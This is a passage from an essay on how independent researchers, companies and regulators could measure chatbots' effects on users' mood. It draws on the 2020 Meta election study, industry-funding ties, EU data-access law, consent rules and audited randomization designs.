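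Independent academics can also build a whole service, as Velez and colleagues did to test covert persuasion. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, paid for the research, and the team controlled both the assignment and the hidden instructions. To make switching easier, they asked participants to have their usual chatbot write a summary of their preferences for the new one. The team still had to pay people to keep using the service. They collected 2,566 final answers, which is a lot for an academic study but far fewer than OpenAI could collect in an afternoon.

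A browser extension lets researchers study people on the product they already use. The trial that took ChatGPT away for two weeks used one, and OpenAI helped pay the participants without influencing the design. An extension could also randomly add a reminder to take a break, or hide features, without the company's cooperation. But it would work only for volunteers on computers, and the company could break it with a redesign. Researchers could also face legal risk. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that researchers who collect data directly from users have sometimes faced legal threats, and that X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate after the group used automatically collected posts to report a rise in hate speech.

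Studies of public posts need the least permission. The university's ethics board classed the Reddit study by Dai and colleagues as not involving human subjects, since the researchers neither intervened in the forum nor tried to identify anyone. Survey organizations can also ask what they like. Both can raise concerns that a company would prefer not to hear, but as earlier sections explain, neither can show that a chatbot caused a small change in mood.

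### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram election study

The closest precedent for a joint study of a live product is the project behind the Facebook and Instagram deactivation experiments. Facebook (2020) announced unusually detailed rules for it. Two academics, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, chose 15 others. Facebook covered the costs but paid none of the 17. The company and the academics registered their plans in advance, and participants explicitly consented to the use of their individual data. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, ran the surveys, and its ethics board approved the study. Facebook could read papers before publication and remove confidential or personal information, but it could not reject them.

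Facebook also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe the project and comment on it publicly. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings and carried out 41 interviews. In Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner describes the research as trustworthy but says that the project should not be a model for others, because its independence existed only with Meta's permission. (Facebook had renamed itself Meta in 2021.)

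His main concern was access. The academics had turned down temporary jobs at Meta to stay independent, which meant they could not hold the raw data about individual users. They checked code and watched on a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it. They had the final say over the design and interpretation, but Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds and would not let them invent new features to test. In a chatbot study, a similar rule would let academics compare versions a company had already built, but not design and test their own version to make people less dependent on the chatbot.

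The academics also didn't always know what they could ask for. One team wanted data on who followed whom, but understood that Meta would not provide it. After a journal had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have done this kind of analysis. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

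Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments on the platform first, and told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. There were good reasons to start with these experiments, which were quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal. But when the first headlines in 2023 suggested that Facebook was not to blame for political polarization, at least 13 other papers were still to come. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made a similar claim in a statement that both Wagner and the journal *Science* thought went further than the results justified.

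Meta and some of the academics saw the project more favourably. Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the outside researchers had full operational and intellectual independence throughout. Tucker told Times Higher Education (*Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*, 2023) that the findings illustrated the value of giving outsiders access to platform data. Wagner agrees that the academics could not have done this research any other way.

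The most serious criticism concerns temporary changes to the platform that the researchers' plans did not cover. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta introduced 63 measures against harmful content around the election, and that these reduced the amount users could encounter during the study. The first papers did not mention the measures. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while somebody measures its pollution. If the measures made the ordinary feed calmer, comparing it with an alternative could still be fair, but would not show the effect of the feed people had in a normal month. A chatbot company could create the same problem, even with good motives, by tightening its safety instructions for the eight weeks of a trial.

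The argument continued in *PNAS*. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, agree that companies have too much power over data access. But both took part in the project, and they strongly reject the suggestion that they let industry partners control how the variables were coded, or that the work was part of an effort to clear the platforms of responsibility. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* maintains that academics lose some control whenever they rely on a platform's classifiers and categories, because other researchers can't reproduce the results. This objection is strong for chatbot logs, since an academic can choose the analysis freely and still depend on a company's definition of "emotional reliance".

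### The case for and against company-run measurement

Only companies can randomly assign versions of a chatbot to millions of people who are using it for their own purposes. The survey described earlier, with 60,000 replies per group, could detect a shift of 0.016 SD. No university could afford to recruit that many regular users, and asking them to switch to an unfamiliar chatbot would change what the study measured. Companies also know which versions exist, when they changed, and which users received them.

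Bak-Coleman and colleagues think journals value this advantage too highly. They argue that a large study with a high risk of bias deserves no priority over a smaller independent one, and that researchers can often establish causes without experiments. Their first point is persuasive, but the second is weaker for aggregate shifts, because self-selection and common shocks can easily produce false effects of a few hundredths of a standard deviation. Without experiments inside live products, researchers would probably never get a clear answer about effects this small.

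The objection to leaving the work to companies is that they would make too many of the choices, including which outcome to measure, for how long, and how strict a test to apply. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that one internal Meta study counted benefits to well-being as significant at p < 0.1. In the 2020 project, leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6% with p = 0.015, but the researchers treated the result as non-significant after correcting for multiple tests. Different teams did the two studies, and the stricter method is usually better. But a company that used lenient tests for benefits and strict tests for harms would make its product look safer than it is.

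Companies may also avoid studying whether their products cause harm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite four Meta employees who told the US Congress that the company had deleted evidence of risks to children using its virtual-reality products, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta said any deletions were meant to protect the privacy of minors. A chatbot company has the same incentive to avoid such research, since a survey of loneliness among its users could later become evidence in a lawsuit.

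Bringing in academics helps only if they are independent. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It found that 49% had at least one author who had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but only 20% of the papers disclosed such a tie. About a third of the academic editors who handled these papers also had ties, and no paper disclosed them.

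These figures count a grant from any of the four companies as a tie, even if the paper concerned a different company's product, so they do not mean that half of the research is biased. Some ties are also hard to avoid, because people who study a platform closely tend to end up working with it. Almost every author with six or more papers in the sample had a tie. However, papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. For chatbots, a comparable bias would produce many studies of vulnerable users and few of models that flatter users.

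Disclosure at least lets readers judge for themselves. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, another paper from the 2020 project, Hunt Allcott reports past consulting on a matter related to Meta, and Matthew Gentzkow reports work for consulting firms whose clients include Meta and Google. Both led the deactivation experiments and took no payment from Meta for them. Those experiments found that leaving Facebook improved people's mood, a result unfavorable to the company.

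### What the law opens to researchers

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some of the data held by very large online services. On 31 August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. These include assessing and reducing risks to users' mental well-being. As of December 2026, researchers can't yet use the designation to get data.

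*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains the two ways researchers can get data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request a company's internal data to study systemic risks or check whether its remedies work. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to study whether Google's AI-written answers take readers away from news sites. Article 40(12) covers unvetted researchers, including those at non-profit organizations, but only for publicly accessible data. That helps people who study social media but will do little for the study of mood, because chatbot conversations are private.

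It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web to answer people (Euronews, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). Stan concludes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (2026) that the rules apply to ChatGPT's information retrieval but not to its chat function. On that reading, a conversation about a divorce would fall outside them. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest it could still be covered, because OpenAI must also assess risks from systems related to its search service, and the chat function may be one.

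ChatGPT's design makes it awkward to separate searches strictly from the rest of a conversation. As Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) notes in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, users no longer have to choose a search mode because ChatGPT can search automatically. If only searches counted, the law might cover one reply in a conversation but not the next. The Commission or the courts will have to settle this, and until they do, OpenAI will probably contest researchers' requests for ordinary conversations.

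Even on a generous reading, the right to request data would not let researchers run their own experiments by assigning people to different versions. The most useful records to request may be those of tests OpenAI has already run. If the company gave two versions to random groups, outsiders could compare how often people in each group stopped using ChatGPT or showed signs of crisis. They would have people's answers about their mood only if OpenAI had asked about it. The 45 million threshold may also exclude smaller companion apps, whose users are among those most likely to be affected.

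The act requires annual independent audits, but Olaizola Rosenblat points out that companies choose their own auditors. Auditors who want to be rehired therefore have a reason to be lenient.

The United Kingdom has taken a first step towards a similar right. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations that give researchers access to online services' data, so the practical effect depends on those regulations. The United States appears to have no equivalent. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would create one, but it was still only a proposal in 2023.

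### Consent, and when a product test becomes research

Facebook's 2012 experiment on emotion drew little attention until the results appeared in a journal in 2014, when many people were angry that the company had tried to change users' feelings without asking them. Cornell University, where one of the authors worked, had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

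Under US federal rules, research is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A company that compares two versions of a product to decide which to release can say it is only developing the product, but if it runs the same test to publish the results, it is doing research. Users run the same risk either way, so this distinction rewards companies for keeping their findings secret. It would make more sense to base the requirement for ethics review on what a test might do to people. Changing the colour of a button needs no review, but a test that could plausibly affect distress, dependence or political beliefs does, whether or not anyone intends to publish it.

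Journals make the imbalance worse. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that journals routinely waive the requirement for ethics approval when companies run the experiments, including experiments meant to alter emotions or voting. If university researchers tried to check those studies by repeating them, their own ethics boards might refuse permission. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend that journals demand approval from an independent board for all research on people, which would also create a record of studies that companies started and never published.

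Ethics boards sometimes allow covert influence. Yale and Columbia exempted the eight-week persuasion trial from full review, though its consent form warned only generally about persuasion. The trial of warm and cold chatbots had full approval, informed consent and continuous monitoring of participants' welfare. General consent suits a live product well. A company could ask users whether they would accept different versions and answer occasional surveys, without telling them which version they have.

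Companies could ask for consent and still have a large enough sample, although they may object that it would be too small or too unusual. If only 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users agreed, the company would have 12 million volunteers, five times as many as the two-version survey needs. Volunteers would differ from other users, perhaps by being more trusting, so the result might not apply to everyone. But the comparison between randomly assigned volunteers would still be fair.

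Keeping a safer version from people is harder to justify. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If that rate held in the holdout of 600,000 people described earlier, about 900 of them would show such signs each week. If the company already had good evidence that a new version handled such conversations better, it would be wrong to leave those people with the old one to get a more precise estimate.

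The company can often avoid the choice by giving everyone the improved response to a crisis and randomizing only features whose effects are uncertain, such as warmth or memory. Or, if it has to release an update gradually for technical reasons, it can randomize the order in which users receive it, so that nobody waits longer because of the research. Where neither is possible, a small outside board, like those used in medical trials, could review the results as they arrive and end the comparison if one version is clearly doing harm. In the 2020 project, Facebook and its research partners promised to stop if unexpected effects appeared, but they did the monitoring themselves.

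### Arrangements that could work

*New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* notes that academics who stay outside a company lack the information they need to interpret its data, while those who go inside usually have to sign non-disclosure agreements. One way to resolve this dilemma is to divide the work so that no single party can shape the result.

An outside team would write the analysis plan, including the main outcome, the smallest effect of interest and the rules for handling missing replies. The company could comment on the plan but not change it. A survey organization would collect the answers about mood and belief, while the company would hold the list of who got which version. A third party would combine the answers with the list only after the plan was public, and would label the groups A and B until the main analysis was finished. This would prevent the company from stopping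 a test early because the answers looked bad, and the outside team from adjusting the analysis to make them look worse.

Outsiders can audit the randomization with little work. The formula that assigns versions usually combines each account number with extra text called a salt, and changing the salt changes the random split. The auditor should supply the salt, because a company that could try 1,000 salts on users who had already answered a baseline survey could pick the split that put the happiest group on the new version. With 60,000 people per group, that group would start about 0.02 SD happier than the other, before any adjustment. The auditor could then recalculate the assignments and compare them with the company's records. If each of 2.4 million people had an even chance of either version, each group would be within about 1,500 people of 1.2 million in 95% of tests, so a larger difference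 from 1.2 million would suggest that some people were missing.

As Meta's temporary measures showed, the company would also have to log every change to the model, its instructions and its filters during the test. Auditors could check the log by using test accounts in both groups and looking for changes in the model's behaviour that no logged change could explain.

Auditors should also check the data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how academics waited almost two years for a Facebook dataset through an earlier partnership, then discovered after publishing several papers that it left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. There was no sign that Facebook did this deliberately. An auditor who compared the number of accounts in the dataset with the number in the company's own systems might have caught the error before anyone used the data.

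Companies could pay into a common fund before each test, and an independent body could choose the researchers and pay them. The academics in the 2020 project protected their reputations by working unpaid, but Wagner notes that researchers in many countries could not afford to. He also thinks a study should not rely wholly on industry money, so public or charitable funders would need to cover part of the cost.

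Finally, the company would register each test of mood or belief before starting it, and the researchers would publish the result within a fixed time, perhaps a year. The company could ask them to remove personal information or security details, and an outside arbitrator would settle disputes. Wagner suggests legal protection for company researchers who tell outsiders more about internal systems. That protection might have prevented the confusion over the data on who followed whom.

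Smaller independent studies would still be a useful check. If an audited rollout found that a chatbot had almost no effect on loneliness while several deactivation trials found effects of 0.10 SD, researchers would have reason to examine whether the studies differed in their comparisons, users or data.

A company that accepted all of this voluntarily would take a risk that its rivals avoid. If it found and published a harm of 0.03 standard deviations, newspapers would report that its chatbot makes people lonelier, while a competitor with a worse product and no study would get no such coverage. A regulator could remove that disadvantage by requiring the same test of every company above a certain size.
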